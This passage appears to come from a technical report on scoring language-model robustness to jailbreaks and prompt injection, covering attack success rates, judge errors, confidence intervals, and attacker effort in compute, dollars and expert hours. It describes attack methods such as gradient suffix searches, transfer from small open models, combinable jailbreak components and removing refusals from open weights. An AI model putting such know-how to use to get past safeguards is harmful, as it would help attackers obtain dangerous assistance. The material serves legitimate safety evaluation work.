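|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 attempts | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 attempts | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 attempts | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 attempts | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 attempts | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

For Opus 4.5, the attack success rate after ten attempts was close to what the formula predicts, but the next ninety attempts added far less than predicted. The easy cases had already succeeded, and the remaining ones took many more attempts. Nobody could have calculated the 63% rate after 100 attempts from the 4.7% rate after one, so a scorecard needs measured results for each number of attempts that matters.

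Another test in the Opus 5 card shows stronger clustering. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios, and 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800. All of the successes came from a single scenario, whereas if they had been spread at random, about nine scenarios would have had at least one. The clustering is partly due to the attacker, which was optimised against the test cases and could reuse an approach that worked.

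The gap between the share of attempts that succeed and the share of goals achieved also depends on how much the successes cluster on the same goals. In the card's coding test, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or 32.5%. The rate per attempt is useful for estimating how many of a large number of untargeted attacks will get through, while the rate per scenario is more relevant to someone who expects a determined attacker with 200 tries.

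Anthropic's later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a worse result for Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, with attack success rates of 0.4% at one attempt and 4.8% at fifteen. By then the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic had also started requiring outside testers to leave its general misuse filters on, and these passed some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Because the goals and conditions had both changed, the rise from 2.0% to 4.8% is not evidence that Opus 5 became weaker. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% at fifteen attempts on the enlarged benchmark, which should be compared with Opus 5's 4.8%.

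The gaps between developers' models are much wider. In Gray Swan's results from December 2026, reported in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the probability of a successful injection across 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Opus 5.5, which succeeded Opus 5 in September, performed similarly or better on every prompt-injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

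### Errors by the judge

Two systems can be equally safe and still receive different scores if the judge makes different mistakes on them. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes.

Consider a test with one response per goal. A share α of the attacks really succeed, and the judge counts a fraction TPR of those. The remaining share, 1 − α, fail, but the judge counts a fraction FPR of them anyway. The expected score is the sum:

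$$E(\text{ASR})=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems both truly succeed half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Suppose there are 100 goals. On the first system, the judge correctly counts 38 of the 50 real successes and wrongly counts 8 of the 50 failures as successes, for an ASR of 0.46. On the second, it correctly counts 45 successes and wrongly counts 15 failures as successes, for an ASR of 0.60. It makes 20 mistakes on each system, but most are missed successes on the first and false alarms on the second, so reporting its overall accuracy would not reveal why the ASRs differ.

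False positives matter most for robust systems, because nearly all attacks on them fail. If 2% of attacks succeed and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the expected measured attack success rate is 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the counted successes are false.

A tester who knows both rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true figure:

$$\alpha=\frac{E(\text{ASR})-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

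For the two systems above, this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, both equal to 0.5. The rates are hard to find because people have to label a sample of responses from each system under each kind of attack, and any error in the rates carries over to the result. With the TPR of 90% and FPR of 5%, a mistake of two percentage points in the FPR would move the estimate of α by more than two points, which could double it or reduce it to zero.

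Judges seem to treat systems differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) noted that Claude 2.1 often gave a distinctive kind of safe response that their judges mistook for harmful, which rarely happened with other models. They also scored one jailbreak with two judges. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT-based judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing their order.

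Mazeika and colleagues (2024) found that ASRs fell when target models wrote longer responses, and recommended that all testers use the same response length. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the drop comes from errors by the judge, since adding text to the end of a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless. If they are right, a standard length would make the scores more consistent without fixing those errors.

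### An experiment with judges and budgets

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much these choices affect a ranking. They ran eight kinds of jailbreak against three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 harmful requests each time, and compared three judges:

- a keyword rule, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success;
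- a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses;
- a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, which follows written instructions to check for refusal and rate how specific and convincing the answer is.

The judges' results differed most for attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data. The keyword rule counted 144 of 150 cases as successes (96.0%), the classifier 94 (62.7%) and Qwen3-30B only 4 (2.7%). Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the keyword rule and the classifier, and last under Qwen3-30B. The researchers read the 50 responses from Vicuna that the scoring model had selected and found that 31 contained no refusal but only translated the request back into English, which didn't help the attacker.

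No judge was the strictest on every attack. For an attack that places the request in a science-fiction story, the classifier recorded a success rate of 0%, while Qwen3-30B recorded 37.3%. The judges may have applied different criteria for success or made different mistakes, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations without independent human labels.

Changing the attack budget also reversed a ranking. In the main test on Vicuna, with Qwen3-30B as judge, the story attack got one response per request and succeeded on 32% of requests. An attack that repeatedly rewords the request got up to 25 responses and succeeded on 64%. When Nguyen and colleagues limited both to five responses, the story attack's success rate rose to 66% and the rewording attack's fell to 16%. The new limit also reduced the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses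 may not explain the whole change. Even with equal numbers of responses, the rewording attack requires extra calls to a model.

The researchers also sent the 50 requests to Llama 2-7B unaltered, 100 times each, at a commonly used default temperature. With one response per request, none of the judges had counted any successes. With 100 responses per request, the keyword rule counted 100% of requests as successes, the classifier 80% and Qwen3-30B 50%. One of the researchers estimated about 42% from an informal reading. Some responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. Still, if even the informal estimate is roughly right, a single refusal from this model was poor evidence that it would keep refusing.

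Part of the increase may come from the judges, because false positives accumulate over repeated tries just as real successes do. If a judge has a false positive rate of f and its mistakes are independent, it will record at least one false success in K failed attempts with probability 1 − (1 − f)^K. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that is wrong about 1% of failed attempts, which would count 39.5% of goals as achieved after 50 tries each, even if every attempt had failed. A judge that works well on single responses may therefore be unsuitable for a test that allows many attempts per goal.

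Nguyen and colleagues ran the full experiment only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs, and they don't claim that their differences are statistically significant. They also didn't validate Qwen3-30B as a judge, and some of the attacks used the same model to guide their search. Changing the judge changed the rankings of attacks, but Vicuna had the highest average ASR of the three models under every judge, so the study doesn't show that the choice of judge changes which model looks safest. The reversal between the two Claude models is evidence that it can, but it comes from a single jailbreak.

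### Sampling error

Even with a perfect judge, an ASR from a limited number of goals will differ somewhat from the underlying probability. A 95% confidence interval shows how large the difference might be. It comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated tests. For n independent goals, and an ASR that isn't too close to 0 or 1, the interval is approximately

$$\text{ASR}\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\text{ASR}\,(1-\text{ASR})}{n}}$$

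Heron 1.1, an invented model, had an ASR of 43% on 200 adaptive jailbreaks, with an interval of about 36% to 50%. Version 1.0 scored 46%. The interval for the change runs from a fall of nearly 13 points to a rise of nearly 7, so the test doesn't show whether the newer version is more robust. Because both versions faced the same goals, the developer could get a more precise answer by counting the goals on which their results differed.

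Nguyen and colleagues' study used 50 requests, so its intervals are wider. An ASR of 50% could reflect a true rate from 36% to 64%. The reversal between the story and rewording attacks is still too large for the choice of requests to explain, since the two differences are about 32 ± 19 points in one direction and 50 ± 17 in the other. These intervals don't account for variation between complete runs.

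When successes are rare, counting them directly is more reliable than using the formula. In the Fable 5.1 card's computer-use test, Anthropic reports two successes in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and five in 2,800 against Opus 5, and describes the difference as indistinguishable from noise. A simple calculation supports this. If the two models were equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, each of the seven successes would be equally likely to occur against either model, and a split at least as uneven as five to two would happen about 45% of the time.

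However, attempts at the same goal usually aren't independent, and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. For the 15 successes in 2,800 attempts in the earlier Opus 5 card, the formula gives 0.3% to 0.8%. But all 15 came from one of the test's 14 scenarios, and one success in 14 is consistent with a true share of vulnerable scenarios anywhere from 0.2% to 34%.

A standard correction replaces the number of attempts n with a smaller, effective number:

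$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here m is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ is the correlation between attempts in the same scenario. With 200 attempts per scenario and a correlation of only 0.05, 2,800 attempts provide about as much information as 256 independent ones. Adding scenarios usually improves the estimate more than adding attempts to existing ones.

The formula breaks down completely when no attack succeeds, because it gives an interval of zero width. The tester can instead find the highest success probability p that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials:

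$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If 100 attack trials produce no successes, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 3%. To claim a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, the tester would need about 3,000 trials without a success.

The Opus 5 card reports that, with its strongest safeguards on, the model withstood all ten attempts in each of 129 web-browsing scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, the upper limit on the attack success rate is 2.3%. Counting all 1,290 attempts separately would lower the limit to 0.23%, but that is valid only if ten attempts in one scenario are as informative as attempts in ten different scenarios.

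A limit on the attack success rate applies only to scenarios and attacks like those in the test. The Fable 5.1 card reports that the automated attacker Anthropic had been using succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 in 40 coding scenarios. A new attacker from Gray Swan, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts in the same scenarios.

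## Scores based on the attacker's effort

An attack success rate (ASR) assumes that every attempt takes the same effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of two models asked for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. If the test allows ten attempts, both models have an ASR of 100%.

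Cryptographers have long scored systems by their work factor, the amount of computation an attacker needs to break them. An attacker with unlimited time could break most ciphers by trying every key, so a cipher's security depends on how much computation real attackers can manage. A work factor for a language model would likewise measure the computation, money or expert time needed to break it. A developer might then aim to make attacks take more effort than they are worth, even if it can't make them impossible.

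### Compute

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications a computer performs. A model with N parameters needs about 2NL of them to process L tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model that writes 250 tokens therefore uses about 4 trillion operations, or 4 TFLOPs.

In their tests, an attack proceeds in steps. At each step the attacker sends one prompt to the target, a judge checks the reply, and the attack on that request stops if it has succeeded. Let λ (lambda) be the number of steps allowed, R(λ) the share of requests broken within that limit, and C(λ) the average compute spent per request. The risk-compute curve plots R against C as λ increases. Compute to 50% risk is the point at which the curve first reaches one half:

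$$C_{@0.5}=\min_{\lambda}\,\{\,C(\lambda) : R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\,\}$$

Suppose each step uses 10 TFLOPs per request, and an attacker has 100 requests. The first step succeeds on 30 of them, and the second succeeds on another 25. All 100 requests went through the first step and 70 through the second, so the average compute is 17 TFLOPs per request and the success rate is 55%. Compute to 50% risk is therefore 17 TFLOPs.

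If an attack never reaches 50%, the metric is infinite, so it can't distinguish an attack that nearly succeeded from one that had no chance. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore add average efficiency, the area under the curve divided by the largest average compute spent. Two attacks on one version of an 8-billion-parameter model both failed to reach 50%, but one was seven times as efficient as the other. As written, the formula gives the average height of the curve, which has no unit, but the paper reports the values as risk per TFLOP. It is probably safer to use them to rank models than to treat them as absolute measurements.

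The whole curve of risk against compute can matter too. When another language model repeatedly reworded the requests, an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model resisted better than its safety-trained counterpart at small compute budgets and worse at large ones. Against the safety-trained model, the compute needed to reach 50% risk varied about fivefold by type of harm, with harassment requiring the most and cybercrime the least.

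### Larger models and the price of a query

To study the effect of model size, Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked three models from the open Qwen2.5 family with 200 harmful requests, allowing up to ten steps per request. One attack picks from eight fixed templates. Another uses the model's gradients to search for a string of characters to add to the request.

| Parameters | Compute to 50% risk, gradient search | ASR after ten steps, gradient search | Compute to 50% risk, templates | ASR after ten steps, templates |
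|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 TFLOPs | 99% | 8.2 TFLOPs | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 TFLOPs | 81% | 13.4 TFLOPs | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 TFLOPs | 73% | 22.8 TFLOPs | 94% |

The gradient search needed 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest. Much of that increase comes from the extra compute each step takes. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so it uses about 15 times as much compute per token, while the judge's compute stays the same. With the paper's formula and average text lengths, a step takes roughly five times as much compute on the largest model, which implies about four times as many steps. If the judge's share were negligible, each step would take 15 times as much compute, and extra steps would explain only a factor of 1.3. The fall in ASR from 99% to 73% shows that the largest model resisted this attack better,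 but by far less than a factor of 20.

In the template attack, by contrast, the judge does most of the computing, so a step takes about the same compute on every target. The rise from 8.2 to 22.8 TFLOPs therefore mostly reflects extra attempts. The ASR after ten steps hardly shows this increase, although a simple count of attempts would have.

The absolute figures need more caution than the ratios because the reported total for templates against the smallest model is only 8.2 TFLOPs, while one verdict from the 8-billion-parameter judge should take about 32 TFLOPs at the stated text lengths.

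Someone who attacks a hosted model through a paid interface pays the provider by the token or by the month, not directly for the computing. The provider's prices depend on competition as well as model size. If the provider halved them, the attack would cost half as much even though the model hadn't changed.

The gradient search needs the target's weights, so an attacker can't run it on a hosted model but can run it on a small open model and try the results on the larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues did this with the 0.5-billion-parameter model as the stand-in and an 8-billion-parameter model as the target. With more searching on the stand-in, the success rate rose quickly to 15% and then levelled off. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) describes jailbreaks found on small open models that also worked on leading commercial systems. In such cases, the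 compute needed to search on the target itself overstates the attacker's effort.

Compute is a better measure of effort for open-weight models, because the attacker runs the target. But those attackers have an easier option than jailbreaking. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), someone who has the weights can use basic techniques to remove a model's trained refusals altogether, with little effort. A work factor should measure the effort required by the easiest route, so basing it on jailbreaking would overstate it here.

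### Money

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* measures the attacker's effort in dollars, based on what model providers charge for each attempt. In July 2026, FAR.AI compared four hosted models: Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI.

The attacks were built from 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. One thousand combinations were drawn at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. There were 360 harmful goals, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were technically specific requests that outside experts had reviewed, and half were more general but plainly harmful.

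Running every jailbreak on every goal and all four models would have taken more than two million conversations, so FAR.AI filtered them in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. The jailbreak faces 8 goals and must succeed on at least 4.
2. It faces 24 different goals and must succeed on at least half.
3. It faces all 72 goals in the domain and counts as universal if it succeeds on at least 75%, or 54 of them.

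| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built | Average cost per jailbreak found | Estimated cost of finding one, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

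The ranges in the last column leave out biology, where the estimate is "over $14,200" for all four models because no universal jailbreak was found.

The averages of $58 and $278 are FAR.AI's total spending on the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, and 63 jailbreaks may include many small variations on the same idea. The last column therefore estimates the cost for an attacker who tests candidates one at a time, screens each on 8 goals, confirms the survivors on about 100, and stops at the first that passes. It also corrects for near-duplicates. Without the screening, the estimates rise to $719–$954 for Grok 4.5 and $1,900–$6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

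The choice of method can change which domain looks weakest. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at a cost of $24. In the one-at-a-time estimate, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok 4.5 failed, at $206. The statement also claims that $58 paid for an attack that worked in every domain. The technical report doesn't support this, because a jailbreak counts in the report if it works in just one domain, and none worked in biology.

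### What a failed search shows

When a search finds nothing, the cost of a jailbreak has no upper limit, but the search still gives some evidence of a lower one. Suppose a share q of all the combinations would work as universal jailbreaks. If n random ones all fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence that q is below about 3/n, just as for any attack with no successes. Someone drawing from the same pool needs 1/q candidates on average to find one that works, which is more than n/3. If each candidate costs c dollars to test, then

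$$\text{average cost of finding a jailbreak}\;\ge\;\frac{n\,c}{3}$$

But nc is what the tester spent, so the bound is a third of that amount. A tester who fails to break a model can double the model's score by spending twice as much on another search that also fails.

The bound also applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If 1,000 candidates have failed but 0.3% of all candidates would work, someone who tries 100 new ones has about a 26% chance of finding a jailbreak. FAR.AI therefore overstates its result when it says it is 95% confident an attacker "will have to spend at least" $14,200. It also reports that same figure for all four models wherever it found no jailbreak, although the formula depends on each model's price per attempt. Readers can't tell from the figure whether Fable 5 is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is stronger than Grok 4.5 in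 biology.

Even so, a lower bound on the attacker's effort is more informative than an infinite value or a blank cell, provided the record also includes the size of the search and the attacks used.

### Errors and omissions in the dollar figures

FAR.AI's automated judge scores each response for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and an attack counts as successful only if all three scores pass. FAR.AI compared the judge's results with human labels on 600 responses. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. Before this comparison, reviewers had rechecked only the cases where the judge and the first human label disagreed, so their review could only lower the error count. Before that review, the rates were 2.9% and 28.5%.

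The judge misses some successful attacks, which makes the 75% threshold much stricter in practice. At the average error rates, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of goals would score about 69% and fall below the threshold. In biology the judge missed a third of the real successes, so even a jailbreak that worked on every goal would score about 67%. The errors can't be uniform, because ten expert-built jailbreaks passed in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Still, the fact that the random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears.

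Judge errors probably don't explain the gap between the models, though. The human-labeled set included 100 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are closely related to the two models that resisted the attack. After review, none of those 200 responses was a real jailbreak.

A more serious limitation is that FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which it considered too expensive to run across so many combinations and goals. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* (2026), FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. For the strongest models, the omitted attacks are the ones most likely to work. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes against both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. In February 2026,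 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

FAR.AI uses its fixed attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires developers to deploy safeguards that stop any known or easily found jailbreak of the listed types from reliably producing usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. FAR.AI set the bar where developers could meet it with publicly described defences that competitors already use. Failing is therefore strong evidence that a developer's safeguards are poor, but passing does little to show that they are good. The launch statement suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, which seems reasonable as long as buyers don't treat a pass as proof that a system is secure.

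FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard with each major release, but the results above date from July 2026, and the companies have since released newer models. OpenAI reports that one of these, GPT-6 Astra, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those percentages seem to measure the model's own refusals rather than the filters around it. They can't be converted into dollars, so finding out how much it costs to break Astra would require a new search.

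### Expert time

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models before and after release, times how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. It tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for biological misuse. Finding a jailbreak for the first took 10 minutes because a publicly known attack worked. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

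Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team of attackers, calls the time needed to break a model "a pretty rough metric". Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms. Recent models from different providers took from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. He attributes improvements in robustness mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, not to more capable models. In data from a public attack competition, the institute found that scores on a standard science test explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness.

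One timed search gives only a rough estimate of the average search time. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour, a single search that takes 7 hours is consistent with an average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. The difference between the institute's two systems has better support than the timings alone, since a known attack broke one and the other required a new attack. But a scorecard that lists expert hours should include how many people searched, how often, and what they already knew.

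The institute's more recent results are also measured in hours:

- On GPT-5.5, it spent six hours developing a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but The Decoder reports that the institute couldn't verify the final version.
- On GPT-5.6, it found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

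These times don't show that safeguards stopped improving after the 7-hour result, because the earlier test covered biology and the later ones covered cyber, and the attackers may have improved. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated methods each time defenders make progress. A constant time to break could therefore mean that both sides improved at the same rate.

Hours of expert time also don't measure the computing used in an attack. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the lab's team using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot. An expert with such a tool may need fewer hours and more computing than one without it, so a record of the break should include both the hours and the computing.

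When nobody succeeds, the total time spent gives a lower bound on the effort needed, as money does. Anthropic said that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak, according to HEAL Security. If their chance of success per hour was constant, the average time needed to find one is probably above 333 hours. Within days of the release, a well-known independent tester announced a bypass using several AI agents together. Anthropic disputes that it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* (2026). The dispute shows that a time to break, like an ASR, depends on an agreed definition of success.

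### Whose costs, and for how long

The cost of breaking a model depends on the attacker, and a skilled one with good tools spends less than a beginner. FAR.AI's dollar figures leave out the cost of building its toolkit, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts. FAR.AI says that its figures compare models under the same conditions and are not market prices. Used that way, the figures work like a fixed attack suite, and the ranking of models matters more than the absolute amounts.

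There is some evidence that the ranking is stable. When FAR.AI varied the settings in its cost formula, Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest model to break, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol remained the most expensive. Random and expert-built jailbreaks also exposed much the same weak points in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across models and domains. But both sets of jailbreaks used the same 67 components, so neither check shows whether these results would hold for a different kind of attack.

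Tests of GPT-5.6 suggest that scores based on effort could vary a great deal depending on who attacks the model. FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, while the institute's experts broke pre-release safeguards on GPT-5.6 within hours. OpenAI searched on a much larger scale than FAR.AI, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed rental price of $1 an hour, that would cost about 50 times FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200.

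An attack also takes much less effort once somebody shares it. The first attacker may spend days finding a jailbreak that later attackers can copy in minutes, as the institute's 10-minute result illustrates. If the model is hosted, its developer can fix the jailbreak, and the next attacker then has to find a new one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. Developers can't fix weights that people have already downloaded, so a shared jailbreak keeps working on those copies.

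A scorecard can record the effort needed to find an attack separately from the effort needed to use it, with a date for each. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, makes a similar distinction in a draft system for rating jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) reports that the draft scores ease of discovery and ease of deployment from zero to three each.

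Whether a price deters an attacker depends on what the attacker stands to gain and what else is available. A cost of $14,200 might deter a curious teenager but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. An attacker who doesn't need a particular model can also choose whichever capable enough model is cheapest to attack. In FAR.AI's test that would have been Grok 4.5, at about $58, and stronger safeguards on Fable 5 would not raise that price.

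## Gaps, grades and composite scores

A test of 8 models against 11 attacks in 11 categories of harm produces 968 attack success rates, far more than anyone choosing a model is likely to read. Most scorecards therefore combine the results into a gap, a grade or an index. These summaries are easier to use, but models with very different weaknesses can receive the same result.

### The resilience gap

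The resilience gap is the safe-response rate on plain harmful requests minus the rate under attack. Goel and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark. They sent 1,200 harmful requests in twelve categories to 39 systems, then applied every attack in their suite to every request, using the same judge throughout. The average safe-response rate fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, a gap of 19.8 points.

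| Category | Safe, plain requests | Safe, under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 59.28% | 52.87% | 6.4 |
| Hate | 88.90% | 63.19% | 25.7 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 79.90% | 56.38% | 23.5 |
| All twelve categories | 79.89% | 60.07% | 19.8 |

Under attack, sexual content had the lowest safe rate of the twelve categories, and hate had the fourth highest. Ranked by the gap alone, however, sexual content is the strongest category and hate the weakest. The systems had already failed on about 41% of plain requests for sexual content, so its safe rate had less room to fall under attack. A system that complied with every harmful request would have a gap of zero, the same as a perfectly safe one.

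The gap is also a net figure. If an attack turns 15 safe responses out of 100 into unsafe ones and 10 unsafe responses into safe ones, the gap is only 5 points. Goel and colleagues therefore also count the changes in each direction.

In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) released version 0.7 of a methodology, which it stressed was not a benchmark. The methodology assigns each jailbreak to exactly one category based on how it works, so testers can state which kinds their suite covers. Version 1.0 of the benchmark followed in October. Maple and colleagues tested eight named open-weight systems on 264 requests in 11 categories. The unsafe rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

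The gap fell from 19.8 to 7.6 points, but the systems, requests, attacks and judge had all changed, so the fall is not evidence that models became safer. For version 1.0, Maple and colleagues kept only requests that at least two of twelve trial systems had answered unsafely, then favoured those that most of the twelve had handled safely. Choosing requests differently would have produced a different gap.

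The 7.6-point average also combines two different groups. The three smaller systems had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged slightly below zero. One of the smaller systems, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also used in generating one attack and choosing settings for others, which may have inflated its gap.

### Judge errors in both conditions

Goel and colleagues tested their judge on a set of 921 items built with the benchmark's attacks. It passed 17.1% of unsafe responses as safe and flagged 29.7% of safe responses as unsafe, which means that it passed 70.3% of safe responses. Correcting the measured 60.07% for these errors, in the same way as for an attack success rate, gives a much higher safe rate under attack:

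$$\frac{0.6007-0.171}{0.703-0.171}\approx 0.81$$

This calculation assumes that the error rates are conditional on the true label, so 17.1% is the share of unsafe responses that passed, not the share of passed responses that were unsafe. It also assumes that the rates from the labelled set apply to the responses of the 39 systems. If they do, the choice of judge greatly affected the reported safe rate. One of the four judges that Goel and colleagues rejected flagged only 12.9% of safe responses but passed 38.6% of unsafe ones, and would have given a safe rate of about 78% for the same responses.

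Applying the same correction to the plain requests gives a true safe rate of 118%, which is impossible. With these error rates, the judge could label at most 70.3% of responses safe, but it labeled 79.89% safe. It must have made false alarms less often on these responses, which are usually easier to judge.

Calculating the true gap therefore requires separate error rates for each condition. Suppose the judge still passed 17.1% of unsafe responses to plain requests. The true gap would then depend heavily on its false alarms:

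| Safe responses to plain requests wrongly flagged | True safe rate, plain requests | True gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.6% | about 0 |
| 10% | 86.1% | 5 |
| 15% | 92.5% | 12 |
| 20% | 99.8% | 19 |

A measured gap of 19.8 points could thus mean that the attacks made almost every system much less safe, or that they mostly caused the judge to make errors. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with some individual results, because all but one attack cut at least one system's safe rate by more than 30 points. But the published error rates aren't enough to determine how large the average effect was.

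In version 1.0, the correction fails even for the responses under attack. The judge had a false-alarm rate of 37.9% on the labelled set. At that rate, it would report at least 37.9% of responses as unsafe, but it reported 18.65%. The labelled responses, which came from only 15 requests, must have been harder to judge than typical ones. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute unsafe rates as precise. MLCommons also recommends checking a judge separately on each family of attack, because a judge with a good average can still get one type of response wrong most of the time.

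### Grades that depend on a reference model

MLCommons converts each system's unsafe rate into one of five grades. All but the top grade depend on how the system compares with a reference system. The cut-offs in its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* imply that the reference system gave unsafe responses to about 15.4% of plain requests.

| Grade | Unsafe rate as a multiple of the reference | Unsafe rate in version 0.5 |
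|---|---|---|
| Excellent | not used | up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | up to 0.5 | up to 7.7% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | 3 or more | 46.3% or more |

Of the 39 systems, 35 got a lower grade under attack than on plain requests, 29 of them by one grade and six by two. The number of grades lost is a crude measure of the damage, because a system whose unsafe rate rose from 23% to 24% would drop from Good to Fair, while one whose rate rose from 24% to 46% would stay at Fair.

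A model's grade can also change when only the reference changes. A model that gives unsafe responses 20% of the time is graded Good if the reference's rate is also 20% (a ratio of 1), but Poor if the reference's rate is 6% (a ratio of 3.3). In version 1.0, the reference is the smaller system with the second-lowest unsafe rate on plain requests. Only three smaller systems completed the test, so adding or removing one could change every grade below Excellent.

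Goel and colleagues intend Good to mean that a system is competitive with the current state of the art, which is useful to someone choosing a model today. But a history of versions has to include the unsafe rate and the name of the reference along with the grade.

Maple and colleagues also argue that comparison with a reference compensates for errors that the judge makes on every system. This is only partly true, because false alarms raise both measured unsafe rates and pull their ratio towards 1. Suppose the reference has a true unsafe rate of 10%, and the judge flags 10% of safe responses and passes 17% of unsafe ones. A system with a true rate of 2% should be graded Very Good, but the judge would measure 11.5% for it and 17.3% for the reference, so it would be graded Good. A system with a true rate of 35% should be graded Poor but would be graded Fair.

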